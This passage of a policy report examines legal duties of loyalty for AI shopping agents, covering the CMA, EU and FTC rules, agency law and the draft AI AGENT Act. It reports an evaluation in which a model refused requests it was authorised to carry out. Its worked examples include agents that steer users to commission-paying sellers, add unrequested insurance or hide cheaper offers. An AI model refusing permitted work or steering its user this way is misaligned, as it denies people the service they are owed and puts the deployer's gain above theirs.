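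One of the paper's examples is an agent that manages a person's shopping and household finances. The CMA lists "hidden incentives or biased recommendations" among the legal risks, along with failing to say that the agent searches only part of the market. Its suggested safeguards include training the agent to disclose incentives and affiliations, requiring confirmation for high-risk actions, keeping strong audit logs, and making liability clear when an agent acts outside the customer's instructions. The liability safeguard would do little for the Mumbai traveller, because the traveller's instructions allowed either flight.

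Under the CMA's guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible to customers for what its AI agent does, just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The London traveller therefore doesn't have to find out whether the preference for the partner airline came from the developer's training or the deployer's prompt. The deployer may separately have a claim against the developer.

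In one example in the guidance, which resembles her purchase, a company's agent asks customers what they want and then recommends the cheapest matching deals. The CMA expects the company to disclose how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers. The results also have to match the customer's criteria. For a flight-booking agent, this would mean disclosing the partnership before the traveller relies on the recommendation.

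This example assumes that the service has promised the cheapest deals. A request for "a flight to Mumbai" doesn't ask for the cheapest one, so the agent could say that the $900 flight matched it perfectly. The requirement to disclose supplier links would still apply, but the requirement to match the customer's criteria protects her less when she specifies less.

The CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, and may force it to compensate customers. EU countries must set a maximum fine of at least 4% of a company's turnover in the countries concerned for cases where their authorities act together against a widespread breach. Many companies earn only a small part of their revenue in those countries, so a 4% limit may amount to far less than the British maximum.

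### Changes under way

The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to update consumer law on dark patterns and other online practices. It consulted on the act in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the end of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text before it became law, so the act does not yet give the Mumbai traveller any rights.

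The Digital Fairness Act could fill a gap in how EU law defines dark patterns. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* notes that EU law has no general definition beyond the one for online platforms. The consultation used a broader description linked to purchases that people would not otherwise have made. A definition based on effects would suit agents, because they can leave out an option without showing a manipulative screen. It would help less if regulators still had to identify an "interface" that caused the harm.

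In the US, the FTC has relied on its existing powers. FTC staff advised in a 2023 article that people should know if an AI product is steering them to a company because of a commercial relationship. In 2024 the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply, mostly about exaggerated claims for AI products or business schemes built around them. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies with companion chatbots, including OpenAI and Alphabet, to explain, among other things, how they make money from user engagement. The 2023 article is the most relevant to the Mumbai purchase, but it is staff advice and not legally binding.

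### What existing law reaches, and what is hard to prove

The traveller can see the $40 insurance charge on her receipt, and the conversation will show whether she agreed to it. Without a record of the conversation, the deployer will struggle to show that she did. The claim doesn't depend on why the agent added the insurance or whether it was good value.

The commission is harder for her to discover, but a regulator with the power to demand documents can easily establish it from the deployer's contract with the airline. In the EU, a payment specifically for a higher ranking and the lack of a clear disclosure would be nearly enough to establish a breach, if the authority accepts that the agent presented search results. A commission at the same rate for every airline would be a harder case, because the contract would contain no payment for preference.

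Recovering the $250 would take the most evidence. Fares change by the minute, so someone has to show that the $650 flight was available when the agent booked and that the agent had found it, which may depend on search results that nobody saved. The deployer can cite any other difference between the flights as the reason for the choice. EU law entitles people harmed by unfair practices to remedies such as compensation or a price reduction, but the traveller would still need to show what the practice cost her, and few people would sue over $250 on that evidence.

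A regulator with the deployer's records can compare, across thousands of bookings, how often the agent chose the partner before and after the commission ended. Even then, the regulator might show a pattern of steering without being able to tell whether any particular traveller was affected.

The deployer can also avoid most of these claims without changing its agent's preference. Suppose it tells the traveller before she buys, "This airline pays us a commission. Would you like the $900 flight, with insurance for another $40?" She says yes to the flight and no to the insurance. The deployer has disclosed the payment, obtained her consent and said nothing false, but she still doesn't know about the $650 flight.

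## What a duty of loyalty would require of an AI agent

A buyer's representative with a duty of loyalty could not defend the $900 sale by saying that the traveller agreed to it, because a client's consent counts only if she knows the facts that would reasonably affect her decision, such as the $650 flight. Several legal scholars want companies that offer AI agents to owe their users the same duty. Others doubt that rules written for brokers and lawyers still work when software does the job.

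### The rules for human agents

A "legal agent" is a person or company that agrees with someone else, the principal, to act on her behalf and under her control. American judges developed agency law case by case, and courts often rely on a summary of it, the Restatement (Third) of Agency. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains most of the rules that matter for a shopping request.

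| Section | Duty of the legal agent | Applied to a shopping request |
|---|---|---|
| 2.02 | Work out, in a reasonable way, what the principal wants done | Treat "under $500" as a ceiling, not as an invitation to spend $499 |
| 8.01 | Act loyally for her benefit in everything connected with the job | Choose between sellers for her sake only |
| 8.02 | Take no material benefit from a third party through the job | Accept no commission from the seller |
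| 8.03 | Do not deal with her as the other side, or on its behalf | Do not sell her the deployer's own stock |
| 8.05 | Do not use her confidential information for anyone else's purposes | Do not tell a seller how much she would pay |
| 8.11 | Make a reasonable effort to pass on facts she would want | Mention the cheaper offer |

The rule on reading instructions matters most when a request is underspecified. The law professor Noam Kolt explains in *Governing AI Agents* that instructions to a legal agent are nearly always open to interpretation. Sometimes the principal leaves them open on purpose, because she expects the agent to know more than she does when it has to act. The agent has to judge what she wants from her words, her conduct and the situation, and it may have to ask her.

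This gives the legal agent a lot of discretion, but the duty of loyalty limits how the agent may use it. Kolt quotes Deborah DeMott, the law professor who served as the Restatement's reporter, as saying that a legal agent may not exploit gaps or arguable ambiguities to benefit itself or a third party unless the principal consents.

According to the Restatement's comments, the rule is practical because without it a principal would have to write long instructions to close off every opportunity for the agent to profit at her expense. A traveller with a loyal agent only needs to say "book me a flight to Mumbai". In the headphones example, the duty sets the profit weight to zero.

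### $450 when $425 was available

An agent can follow an instruction and still break the duty of loyalty. In Riedl and Desai's example, the user set a $500 limit, and the agent paid its company's partner $450 for an item that another seller offered at $425.

The agent stayed within its instructions. It arguably misread them, since people who set a maximum price rarely want to pay more than they have to, but the argument that it was disloyal doesn't depend on this. The items are identical, so the deal with the seller is the only reason for spending the extra $25. If the deployer were the user's legal agent, it would have put its own benefit ahead of hers (section 8.01), taken a benefit from the seller (8.02) and withheld the lower price from her (8.11).

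If the partner had also charged $425, the user would have lost nothing, but the deployer would still have breached its duty of loyalty under section 8.02 by taking a commission without her consent. If the deployer had no deal with the partner and its agent had overlooked the cheaper offer, the mistake might have breached the duty of care but not the duty of loyalty.

Riedl and Desai also imagine an agent that buys the more expensive of two identical phonographs because the seller is committed to ending animal cruelty, a value the model learned in training. Although the deployer earns nothing from this choice, Riedl and Desai consider it disloyal because the user pays extra for a value she never asked the agent to promote.

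The usual training goals of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness don't rule out the $450 purchase, because the agent found the item, stayed under budget and did no visible damage. Riedl and Desai therefore want developers to train for loyalty as well. They also note that the February 2025 version of OpenAI's published rules for its models ranked users' instructions below those in the system prompt. That order makes sense for a shop's own assistant, which may decline to discuss a competitor's products. But if a company offers an assistant as the user's personal shopper, a hidden preference for certain sellers in the system prompt can override what the user wants.

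The remedies for disloyalty would also make some cases easier to prove. The traveller who paid $900 might struggle to show that the agent had found a comparable flight for $650. But Cheong, Hua and colleagues explain in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that a disloyal legal agent may have to give up its profit as well as compensate the principal for her losses. The traveller could therefore probably claim the partner airline's $135 commission without proving which other flights were available.

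### When consent counts

Agency law allows a legal agent to take a commission if the principal consents. Under section 8.06, the agent must act in good faith, deal fairly with her and disclose every fact that it knows, or should know, would reasonably affect her judgement. Her consent must concern a specific transaction, or a type of transaction she could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship.

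DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, compares this standard to the one for consent to an intentional wrong, which requires that the person was actually willing. Agreeing to have an agent does not mean agreeing to everything it might do.

A line in the terms of service saying that the company "may earn commission" would probably fail this test, since it leaves out which sellers pay, how much they pay and what the user gives up. Telling the Mumbai traveller about the airline's commission before she buys is better, but she would also want to know about the $650 flight. If the goods are identical, full disclosure makes steering hard, because few people would pay $450 after hearing that the same item costs $425 elsewhere and that only the more expensive seller pays the deployer.

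Section 8.06 makes an exception for facts that the principal has indicated she doesn't want to know. A user who tells her agent to spare her the details may therefore give up some of this protection without realising it.

A deployer could also try to narrow the job it has agreed to do. DeMott distinguishes consent to disloyalty from an agreement about what the agency covers, which can be much less specific. In *Kohler v. Leslie Hindman* (1996), the owners of a painting attributed to Théodore Rousseau consigned it to an auction house. Without telling the owners, the auction house promised a collector that he could return the painting if an expert later decided it was not a Rousseau. He bought it, an expert rejected the attribution, and he returned it. The court found no breach of loyalty because the owners' contract gave the auction house "sole discretion" to cancel a sale that might expose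 it to liability.

A deployer could write terms that give it sole discretion over which sellers its agent considers. The comparison with *Kohler* is imperfect because that case concerned the cancellation of a sale, whereas a shopping agent's main job is choosing what to buy. But courts generally allow contracts to modify fiduciary duties, according to *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the paper by Cheong and colleagues, and users of dominant platforms have no real power to negotiate the terms. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks argues that a company that encourages people to trust its AI system should not be able to disclaim the duty in standard terms.

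### From personal data to purchases

Proposals to treat technology companies as fiduciaries began with personal data. TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties* traces them to Ian Kerr, who observed in 2001 that some relationships between online service providers and users have every element of a fiduciary relationship. Daniel Solove applied the idea to data privacy in a 2004 book.

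The idea became widely known through Jack Balkin, who in 2015 called for treating companies that collect and use large amounts of personal data as "information fiduciaries". He argued that these companies should owe duties similar to those of a financial adviser who handles a client's assets. Cheong and colleagues report that legislators discussed the proposal, but that the debate stayed mostly academic.

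Later writers applied the idea to AI systems, and *Governing AI Agents* describes two attempts. Anthony Aguirre and colleagues proposed in 2020 that AI systems should put their users' interests ahead of other parties'. In 2023, Sebastian Benthall and David Shekman, writing on the design of fiduciary AI, favoured rules that depend on the setting. They drew on Helen Nissenbaum's theory that the proper use of information depends on the norms of the context in which people shared it.

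Kolt also suggests that a duty of loyalty could require an AI agent to tell users about facts that might create a conflict of interest and to keep their information confidential. The law could also presume disloyalty until someone explains how the agent's actions served the user. This presumption would help with close decisions, because the deployer has most of the evidence.

Lange bases the duty on what a product's design leads people to expect. An assistant that seems attentive and concerned for a user's interests invites the user to rely on the company behind it, and the company can't withdraw that invitation in its contract. Whether a duty arises depends on what the assistant is for, how much people tell it and how long they are meant to use it. Lange thinks a general assistant that someone has used for months would qualify. A booking tool that a traveller uses once might not, though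 an ordinary agency relationship can cover a single purchase.

A Stanford policy brief by Genasci Smith and colleagues also recommends a duty of loyalty for companies that develop or deploy consumer agents.

### Who would owe the duty

Software cannot owe a duty under current law. A comment in the Restatement, which Kolt quotes, treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", at least "at present". Cheong and colleagues add the practical point that liability deters human agents because they have money, reputations and freedom to lose, while an AI agent has none of these.

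Most supporters of a duty of loyalty think a company would owe it. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) places the duty on the companies that design and deploy the agents, and Marks places it on the deployer. Even *Agents Aren't Agents*, which is sceptical of comparing AI agents to legal agents, concludes that the service provider is the only plausible legal agent.

Deciding which company is responsible can still be difficult. Cheong and colleagues point out that the companies that train, host and adapt a model, and those that provide its tools, all shape what the agent does. If the agent books the wrong date, any of them might be at fault. A commission is easier to trace, because one of these companies receives the money. A court could order that company to give up an undisclosed commission without working out why the model chose the flight. Such an order wouldn't help if the developer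 had trained the model to favour a seller without being paid for it.

Cheong and colleagues also doubt that AI agents can meet a legal agent's duty to disclose. A model's account of its reasoning may not match how it reached its answer, and models are often confident when they are wrong. An agent's claim that it chose a flight for its departure time is therefore weak evidence that a commission from the airline played no part. But the deployer knows whether it has a contract with the airline, so it can disclose the commission without relying on the model's explanation.

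Under agency law, undivided loyalty to the user would not require an AI agent to follow harmful instructions or ignore the developer's safety rules, since section 8.09 requires obedience only to lawful instructions. A deployer can refuse to help with fraud and still prevent its own revenue from influencing which flight the agent chooses.

### Whether the user has enough control

A legal agent acts under the principal's control. In 2013, an American appeals court rejected a claim that Priceline was its customers' agent and had made a secret profit, because the customers lacked that control (summarised in FindLaw's *Johnson v. Priceline.com, Inc*, 2013). Customers using Priceline's Name Your Own Price service specified the dates, the area, a minimum star rating and the price they would pay, but not the hotel. Priceline accepted a bid only if it could get a room for less, and it kept the difference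 on top of its stated fee.

The court held that Priceline was not their agent. As DeMott explains, once a customer had submitted a bid, she had no say in how Priceline obtained the room or what it paid. The transaction was almost instantaneous, so she had no time to give further instructions, and setting limits on a choice in advance does not count as control.

An AI agent that buys immediately after a one-line request resembles Priceline's bidding service. If courts followed the same reasoning, a deployer could, perversely, strengthen its defence by making its agent consult users less. But Priceline filled bids from its own inventory, whereas an AI agent may search other companies' websites for the user. An agent that works for several minutes, shows its progress and accepts corrections also lets the user intervene, which Priceline's customers could not do.

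A clause saying that the deployer "is not your agent" would not necessarily settle whether it is one. DeMott notes that most American courts look at the actual relationship, although cases in Minnesota give such disclaimers more weight.

Cheong and colleagues argue that users lack control in a deeper sense, because they cannot see or change the system prompt, the model's training or its safety filters. But a fiduciary duty doesn't always require the person it protects to have control. The beneficiary of a trust usually cannot give the trustee orders, and her inability to protect herself is one reason for the duty. Lange and Marks both argue that a duty can arise from how a company presents its service and how people rely on it. On this view, the user's lack of control strengthens her claim to be owed a duty.

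A duty based on reliance could also protect people who only want advice. According to *Agents Aren't Agents*, someone who asks ChatGPT to research the cheapest flights has no agency relationship with it, because it doesn't deal with anyone else on her behalf. The experiments with sponsored flights mostly tested recommendations of this kind.

Neither approach would much help a customer who books through an airline's own AI agent, because she is the other party to the sale and knows that the agent represents the airline.

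### Shareholders and other users

In a well-known 2019 critique of information fiduciaries, Lina Khan and David Pozen argued that a company cannot be loyal to its users if its business depends on exploiting them and its directors also owe duties to shareholders. Lange notes that they also doubted whether anyone could enforce the duty at scale, and feared that calling companies fiduciaries would get in the way of stronger measures.

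A company can have shareholders and still be a fiduciary, because its directors may pursue profit only within the law. Investment firms, for example, owe duties to their clients. Lange accepts that a fiduciary may run a profitable business and proposes a duty of loyalty as a complement to regulation and competition policy.

The source of revenue is a bigger problem than the shareholders. An investment adviser can earn its income from clients' fees, but a free shopping assistant may depend almost entirely on money from sellers. The objection is therefore much stronger against a free assistant than against one that users pay for.

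Marks thinks the information-fiduciary proposal failed because it didn't fit digital platforms, which lack a defined purpose, aren't delegated much by their users, and don't depend on the kind of trust that leaves a person vulnerable. Marks sees AI systems as different because companies market them as advisers, therapists, agents and companions. Cheong and colleagues agree that users delegate far more to AI agents than to platforms, but conclude that AI agents cannot meet a legal agent's duties.

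This distinction seems right for purchases. Someone who writes "book me a flight to Mumbai" has asked the agent to do something specific for her, unlike someone scrolling through a social network.

A deployer with millions of users will also face conflicts between users. Two travellers may ask the same agent for the last cheap seat on a flight. The Restatement has rules for a legal agent that represents both sides of a deal, but these travellers are competing to be the buyer. Serving them in the order they asked would probably be loyal, while secretly giving priority to users on more expensive plans probably wouldn't be. Lange leaves conflicts between users to later work.

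### Loyalty when the request is vague

A duty to serve the user's interests may seem to require nothing in particular if nobody knows what she wants. Even she may not know until she has seen some options.

Agency law requires less information than this objection assumes. In DeMott's account, a legal agent is an extension of the principal and tries to carry out her wishes, unlike fiduciaries who decide what is best for someone else. The duty of loyalty mainly restricts the agent's reasons for acting. The Mumbai traveller might prefer a nonstop flight on Tuesday or a cheaper one on Thursday. A loyal agent could reasonably book either, or ask her, but it couldn't choose the Tuesday flight because its airline pays a higher commission.

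The same restriction applies to questions. In the headphones example, the deployer could stop its agent from asking by overstating how much a question burdens the user. This would be disloyal if the deployer did it because the answers were costing it commission, but not if it did it because users kept complaining about questions. An outsider would see the same behaviour in both cases, and the deployer might well have both motives. A presumption of disloyalty would at least require the deployer to produce the complaints.

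When users form their preferences during the conversation, loyalty would also cover which options the agent shows and how it describes them. *Governing AI Agents* suggests training agents to remain uncertain about what their users want, which would make them more likely to ask. This would help with honest misunderstandings, but the deployer would still have a reason to prefer one answer.

### Paternalism and the cost of free services

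A company that has to act in users' best interests might start to overrule them. Erickson considers a user who asks which vape is best. A strict reading of the duty might require the agent to refuse, since vaping is probably bad for her. Erickson would have the agent refuse only illegal or seriously unethical requests, and otherwise warn the user about the risks and help. The severity of the harm and its effect on other people would matter too, and Erickson admits that the line is hard to draw.

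A duty modelled on agency law should be less paternalistic than one modelled on medicine, because a legal agent has to follow lawful instructions even when it disagrees. If the traveller hears about the $650 flight and still wants the $900 one, a loyal agent buys it. But agents can be too cautious in practice. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals* found that a model refused requests it had authority to carry out.

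Loyalty could also make a free service unprofitable. In the headphones example, the deployer earns 27 per user by always buying pair B, but an average of 11.25 if the agent asks and buys the right pair. With users' informed consent, a loyal deployer could keep the 11.25. If the law banned commissions altogether, the deployer would have to charge users instead.

Suppose it charged a fee of 11.25 and headphone prices stayed the same. The user's expected benefit would be 79.5 − 11.25 = 68.25, which is more than the 60 she gets from a free agent that steers her. At a fee of 27, she would get 52.5 and would do better with the free agent. The break-even fee is 19.5. These figures are invented, but they show that losing a free service doesn't necessarily leave users worse off. But some people couldn't afford even a small fee and would lose the service altogether.

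### Banning conflicts or disclosing them

A duty of loyalty could ban payments from sellers altogether, or allow them when the user gives informed consent.

| | Strict ban | Informed consent |
|---|---|---|
| The $450 purchase | Prohibited | Allowed only if she knows about the $425 offer and agrees |
| A commission that costs her nothing | Prohibited | Allowed if she agrees |
| What an investigator looks for | A payment from the seller | A payment, and whether she had the facts when she agreed |
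| Main weakness | Removes harmless revenue along with harmful revenue | People may agree without taking in what the conflict means |

Erickson treats disclosure as the minimum. For example, a platform that has received funding from payday lenders should say so when a user asks about small-business loans. If the conflict is harmful enough, the agent may decline to answer. Lange is stricter, requiring a company to eliminate a conflict if it can, and otherwise to neutralise it so that it no longer affects the company's judgement. If the company can do neither, it must stop the activity.

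Many people in the eBook experiments chose sponsored books despite a warning and a label, which favours a stricter rule than simple disclosure. But section 8.06 requires more than a label, because the user has to know every fact that would reasonably affect her judgement. Fuller disclosure weakened the chatbot's influence in the political experiment, so it might help in shopping too.

A deployer could also remove much of the conflict by accepting the same fixed fee from every airline. It would then earn the same amount from the $900 and $650 flights, whereas a percentage commission would pay more for the $900 one. A fixed fee still gives the deployer a reason to sell the traveller a ticket when she would do better to wait or stay at home. Passing the whole fee on to her as a discount would remove that reason, but the deployer would then need another source of income.

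Informed consent works best when the user is present to give it. Someone who lets an agent buy her groceries every week doesn't want to approve each commission, and section 8.06 would let her consent to that type of payment in advance. But she can't know in advance which cheaper products the agent will pass over. For purchases that nobody reviews, a ban or a fixed fee would protect her better than a disclosure she read months earlier.

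## Proposals to impose loyalty by statute

American courts could take years to decide whether a deployer is its users' legal agent, and the Priceline case suggests that some would say no. A statute could impose the duty of loyalty directly. A Stanford University policy brief and a US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, proposed this in 2026.

### The Stanford proposal

Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that judges will create the duty of loyalty on their own, because a principal in agency law is expected to control her agent directly and users have little control over a deployer's system. In their brief, they therefore use agency law as a template and ask Congress to enact the duty.

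Both the developer and the deployer would owe it, though the brief doesn't explain how they would share the damages. They would have four obligations:

- They must disclose any material commercial relationship that could influence the agent's decisions, such as a referral fee or a revenue share.
- They must not let the agent steer users toward their own products or partners "in ways that materially undermine the user's interests".
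- They may use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to another use.
- They must get her consent before the agent takes certain high-stakes actions or acts in sensitive areas that the statute lists, such as financial services.

Disclosing a commission would satisfy the first obligation but not the second. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure helps only people who have the time and skill to evaluate it and a good alternative if they dislike the terms. Their example of steering is a travel agent that books an expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper ones with better reviews.

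The data rule would apply even when the user loses nothing. A company whose agent shops at other stores, as Amazon's Buy for Me does, could not study those purchases to learn about its competitors unless users agreed.

The duty would apply only when an agent acts on authority that a user has delegated to it, and only within the delegated task. This limit is based on a 1974 law on employee benefit plans, which makes a company a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. A deployer could therefore still sell ads elsewhere in its app. An agent that only recommends a flight might fall outside the duty, because the user still buys the ticket.

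Genasci Smith and colleagues would start with regulated sectors such as healthcare and finance, where companies already balance duties to patients or clients against duties to shareholders. This is cautious, but it would delay protection for most shopping, including their own hotel example. The Mumbai traveller's $40 insurance policy might be covered from the start as a financial product, but her $900 ticket probably would not be.

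### Where the AI AGENT Act stands

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released a discussion draft of the act on 29 June 2026 and introduced it on 21 July as S. 5051, with no co-sponsors (Congressional Record, 2026). Genasci Smith and colleagues still called it a discussion draft in August, but by then it was a bill before the Senate Commerce Committee. It had apparently gone no further by early December. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, and the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so a senator will almost certainly have to reintroduce the bill.

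The bill is related to an older one, the ACCESS Act, which Warner first introduced in 2019 (DLA Piper, 2026). Its 2025 version would let people appoint a company to manage their accounts on large communication services. Congress has not passed it.

Other proposals in Congress deal with problems other than loyalty. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft from Senate negotiators that would give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley plans a bill to make companies liable for attacks by their agents. Neither would replace a duty of loyalty, because a company can take great care to prevent accidents and attacks and still let its agent choose a flight based on the commission it earns.

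### What the act would do

The act is meant to increase competition between agents as well as make them loyal. It applies to online platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. These platforms would have to let users appoint an outside agent to shop, post and manage settings on the same terms as the users themselves.

The June draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) defines a "custodial user agent" as software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large platform on her behalf in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". The company that offers the agent must register with the FTC before the agent uses a platform's interface. The FTC can remove a company from the register if the company or its agent violates its duties under the act.

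*A Framework for America's AI Future*, from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, describes agents under the act as having a duty of loyalty. The June draft sets three prohibitions and a duty of care but does not use the phrase "duty of loyalty".

| Wording in the June draft | What it could mean for the Mumbai purchase |
|---|---|
| No conduct that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user" | The agent may not buy the $900 ticket for the commission when a comparable one costs $650 |
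| No conduct that "will result in any reasonably foreseeable harm to the user" | Overpaying could be a breach even if no airline paid a commission |
| No conduct that "is inconsistent with the directions or reasonable expectations of the user" | The agent may not silently add $40 of insurance; the fare is less clear because she set no limit |
| The "care, skill, and diligence" of an ordinarily prudent person in a similar position | The agent must search competently and ask when a sensible assistant would |

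The first prohibition applies only to the agent, which the draft defines as software. The draft uses a separate term, "custodial user agent provider", for the company behind it. Commissions go to the company, so a deployer could argue that the software never benefits and the prohibition never applies. A court would probably reject this argument, because accepting it would leave the clause with almost nothing to prohibit. Adding "or its provider" would remove the doubt.

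The draft would not let users waive these duties "by any form of user consent", but agency law allows informed consent to a conflict of interest. Read literally, the draft might stop an agent from buying the $900 ticket for a traveller who knows about the $650 flight and prefers the expensive one. A court would more likely decide that a purchase she chose with full knowledge was not to her detriment.

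The draft is also stricter about data than the Stanford proposal. An agent could not sell a customer's data or use it for advertising or profiling, even if the customer agreed.

### Agents that belong to a platform

A shop that supplies its customers' agent has a conflict of interest. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, reads the June draft as covering this case. Under this reading, a customer could bring her own agent to Amazon, and if she used Alexa instead, Amazon would have to ensure that Alexa served her interests. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, by contrast, says the bill assumes that people will get their agents from third parties.

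The text mostly supports Goodman. It lets the FTC set special terms for "any custodial user agent provided by a large online platform provider", which would make no sense if a platform's agent could never qualify. But Amazon could argue that Alexa for Shopping is part of its shop, like a search bar, and that customers have not authorised it to represent them. This argument is weaker when a customer tells Alexa to buy a pair of headphones once the price drops, because she has delegated the purchase to it.

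Even if the duties applied to Alexa, the registration rule might not. The draft requires registration before an agent uses the interface for outside agents, and Alexa already has access to Amazon's shop. The FTC could still seek fines, but removing Amazon from the register might make no practical difference.

Agents that operate a user's own browser raise a similar problem. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address agents that visit a platform "as" the user. They don't need the special interface, so their deployers may have no reason to register. The definition of a custodial user agent could also reward secrecy, since a deployer could argue that an agent that was neither transparent nor documented did not meet it.

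The size threshold leaves out other agents. An agent that bought tickets only from airlines' own websites might never deal with a platform that has 50 million monthly customers. If it also shopped on Amazon, it would qualify, and the duties might then apply to all its purchases, because the wording of the duties is not limited to large platforms.

### A request with several acceptable readings

Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than she expected. The bill does not settle who should bear the loss. If the agent made an honest mistake, the duty of care is the main question. If the hotel paid the deployer, the ban on benefiting at the user's expense matters too.

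In the headphones example, a user asks for "good travel headphones", and the agent buys pair B, which earns the deployer 27, instead of pair A, which earns it 6. Under the draft, this purchase would follow the user's directions and probably her expectations, because B is a reasonable reading of her request.

The ban on benefiting at the user's expense applies to the three-quarters of users who mainly wanted a low price, since they got B, which is worth 50 to them, when A is worth 80. The others got the pair they would have chosen and were not harmed. Because the agent never asked users what they wanted, purchase records don't show which buyers mainly wanted a low price. The FTC could survey a sample of buyers to estimate how many were worse off, but it would struggle to identify each of them.

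The duty of care may be easier to apply. Asking first serves the average user best, even after the small cost of answering, so a prudent assistant would ask. The FTC could show that the agent routinely skipped questions that were clearly worth asking, without proving that commissions were the reason. If answering a question cost the user 20, the agent could prudently skip it, but it should then buy A, which is better for the average user.

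Under the Stanford proposal, the deployer would have to disclose the commissions, and it could not steer users to B if doing so materially undermined their interests. The average loss from steering, compared with asking, is 19.5 on a $180 purchase, which seems material. The consent rule would probably not apply, because headphones are not a high-stakes purchase.

### Small hidden margins

In Riedl and Desai's example of a $450 purchase, the user clearly loses $25. Suppose instead that the deployer's partner charges $428, another seller charges $425 for the same item, and the partner pays the deployer the extra $3.

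The June draft sets no minimum size for a detriment, so the $3 should count as one. Under the Stanford proposal, $3 might not be enough to "materially" undermine the user's interests. The deployer would still have to disclose the arrangement if the relationship was material, and a deal that changes which seller the agent picks is probably material.

Suppose both sellers charge $425 and the partner pays the $3 commission out of its own profit. The user loses nothing, so the draft's first prohibition doesn't apply. The draft also contains no specific duty to disclose commissions. The user could argue that she reasonably expects her agent to tell her about them, but that argument is less certain to succeed than one based on an express rule. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* says affiliate links may be acceptable if the agent has not put its own interests above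 the consumer's, which supports reading the draft as permitting the undisclosed commission. The Stanford proposal would require disclosure here too, and ordinary agency law would forbid the payment without the user's informed consent.

If a statute excuses small losses, the exemption should depend on the total loss across users, because a deployer that collects $3 on each of 10 million purchases earns $30 million.

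### Who has to prove what

The draft lets the FTC enforce it and lets users complain to the agency, but gives them no express right to sue. To prove that the deployer steered the Mumbai traveller, the FTC would have to show that the purchase benefited the deployer and left her worse off. It might not have to show that the deployer intended this, because the prohibition concerns the effect of the conduct. However, an agent's violations count against the company when they form "a pattern or practice", so one overpriced ticket would probably not be enough.

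The FTC may recognise independent bodies to certify agents. These bodies would publish standards at least as strict as the act's duties and check agents periodically. An agent with a current certificate is presumed to comply with the duties unless the FTC produces evidence to the contrary. Kolt suggests nearly the opposite, a presumption of disloyalty.

A certifier could not get most of its revenue from any single agent company or platform, but it could get a third from each of three agent companies and would then have reason not to upset any of them. The presumption is therefore worth giving only if certifiers test for steering and sometimes refuse certificates.

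Deployers would have to keep real-time records of what their agents do and give users those records on request. The draft doesn't make clear whether the records must include options the agent found but did not buy. If the record left out the $650 flight, the traveller could see that the agent bought a ticket but not that it passed over a cheaper one. The FTC could require more detail when it writes the regulations.

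| Question | Stanford proposal | AI AGENT Act, June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Does harmless commission need disclosure? | Yes, if the relationship is material | No specific rule |
| How large must the user's loss be? | Enough to materially undermine her interests | No stated minimum |
| Can the user agree to the conflict? | Disclosure alone does not permit harmful steering | She cannot waive the duties |
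| Who enforces the duty? | Regulators, with private lawsuits as a possible addition | The FTC |
| Who has the burden of proof? | Not specified | The FTC, with a harder task if the agent has a certificate |

### Small losses and large penalties

Genasci Smith and colleagues think private lawsuits would not be enough, because users can't see when an agent is steering them and each user loses little. They also want Congress to require companies to report harmful incidents to the FTC, including cases where an agent books a costly partner hotel. A company that profits from such bookings might not classify them as incidents, so the reports would probably reveal more honest errors than deliberate steering.

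The AI AGENT Act would address the problem with fines. It would treat a breach like a violation of an FTC rule and count each affected user as a separate violation, each with a maximum civil penalty of more than $50,000. Suppose a deployer steers 10,000 travellers to the $900 flight. It earns $102.50 more on each ticket than it would from the $650 flight, or about $1 million in total, but could in theory be fined more than $500 million.

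A court would probably impose much less. If the deployer had a 5% chance of being caught, a fine of about $20.5 million, or $2,050 per traveller, would cancel its expected gain. The FTC would also have to show that the deployer knew, or should have known, that it was breaking the rule. A deployer that found a profitable prompt by trial and error could claim ignorance, but that claim would be harder to believe if it had tracked the commission from each version.

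### Whether anyone can audit loyalty

Goodman argues that the technology the draft depends on does not exist yet. A reliable record would have to show why an agent acted, and a model's written reasoning is not dependable enough to do this. People weigh price, quality, status and ethics differently, so a plausible wrong guess about what a user wants may be hard to distinguish from a choice that favours the deployer. When several agents work together, investigators may not be able to tell which one caused the harm.

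This is a serious problem for any rule that depends on an agent's reasons, but less so for a rule about effects, because the FTC can compare commissions and prices across thousands of purchases. Goodman doesn't think the missing technology rules out legislation, since a law can push companies to develop it if the government can support auditing.

Genasci Smith and colleagues see a simpler weakness in the draft, which does not require companies to use the standards it calls for. It tells the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, only to identify or develop standards for verifying agents and recording their actions. The brief recommends making registration conditional on compliance with the standards for verifying what a user has authorised.

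### Costs for new companies

Registration, detailed records and outside assessments would cost a start-up more, relative to its size, than they would cost Amazon. The draft makes no exception for small companies. It counts a person who runs an agent only for herself as a provider, so a hobbyist with an open-source agent would have to register before the agent could use a platform's interface. The FTC would have up to 180 days to evaluate each registration, and the text doesn't make clear whether a new agent could operate in the meantime.

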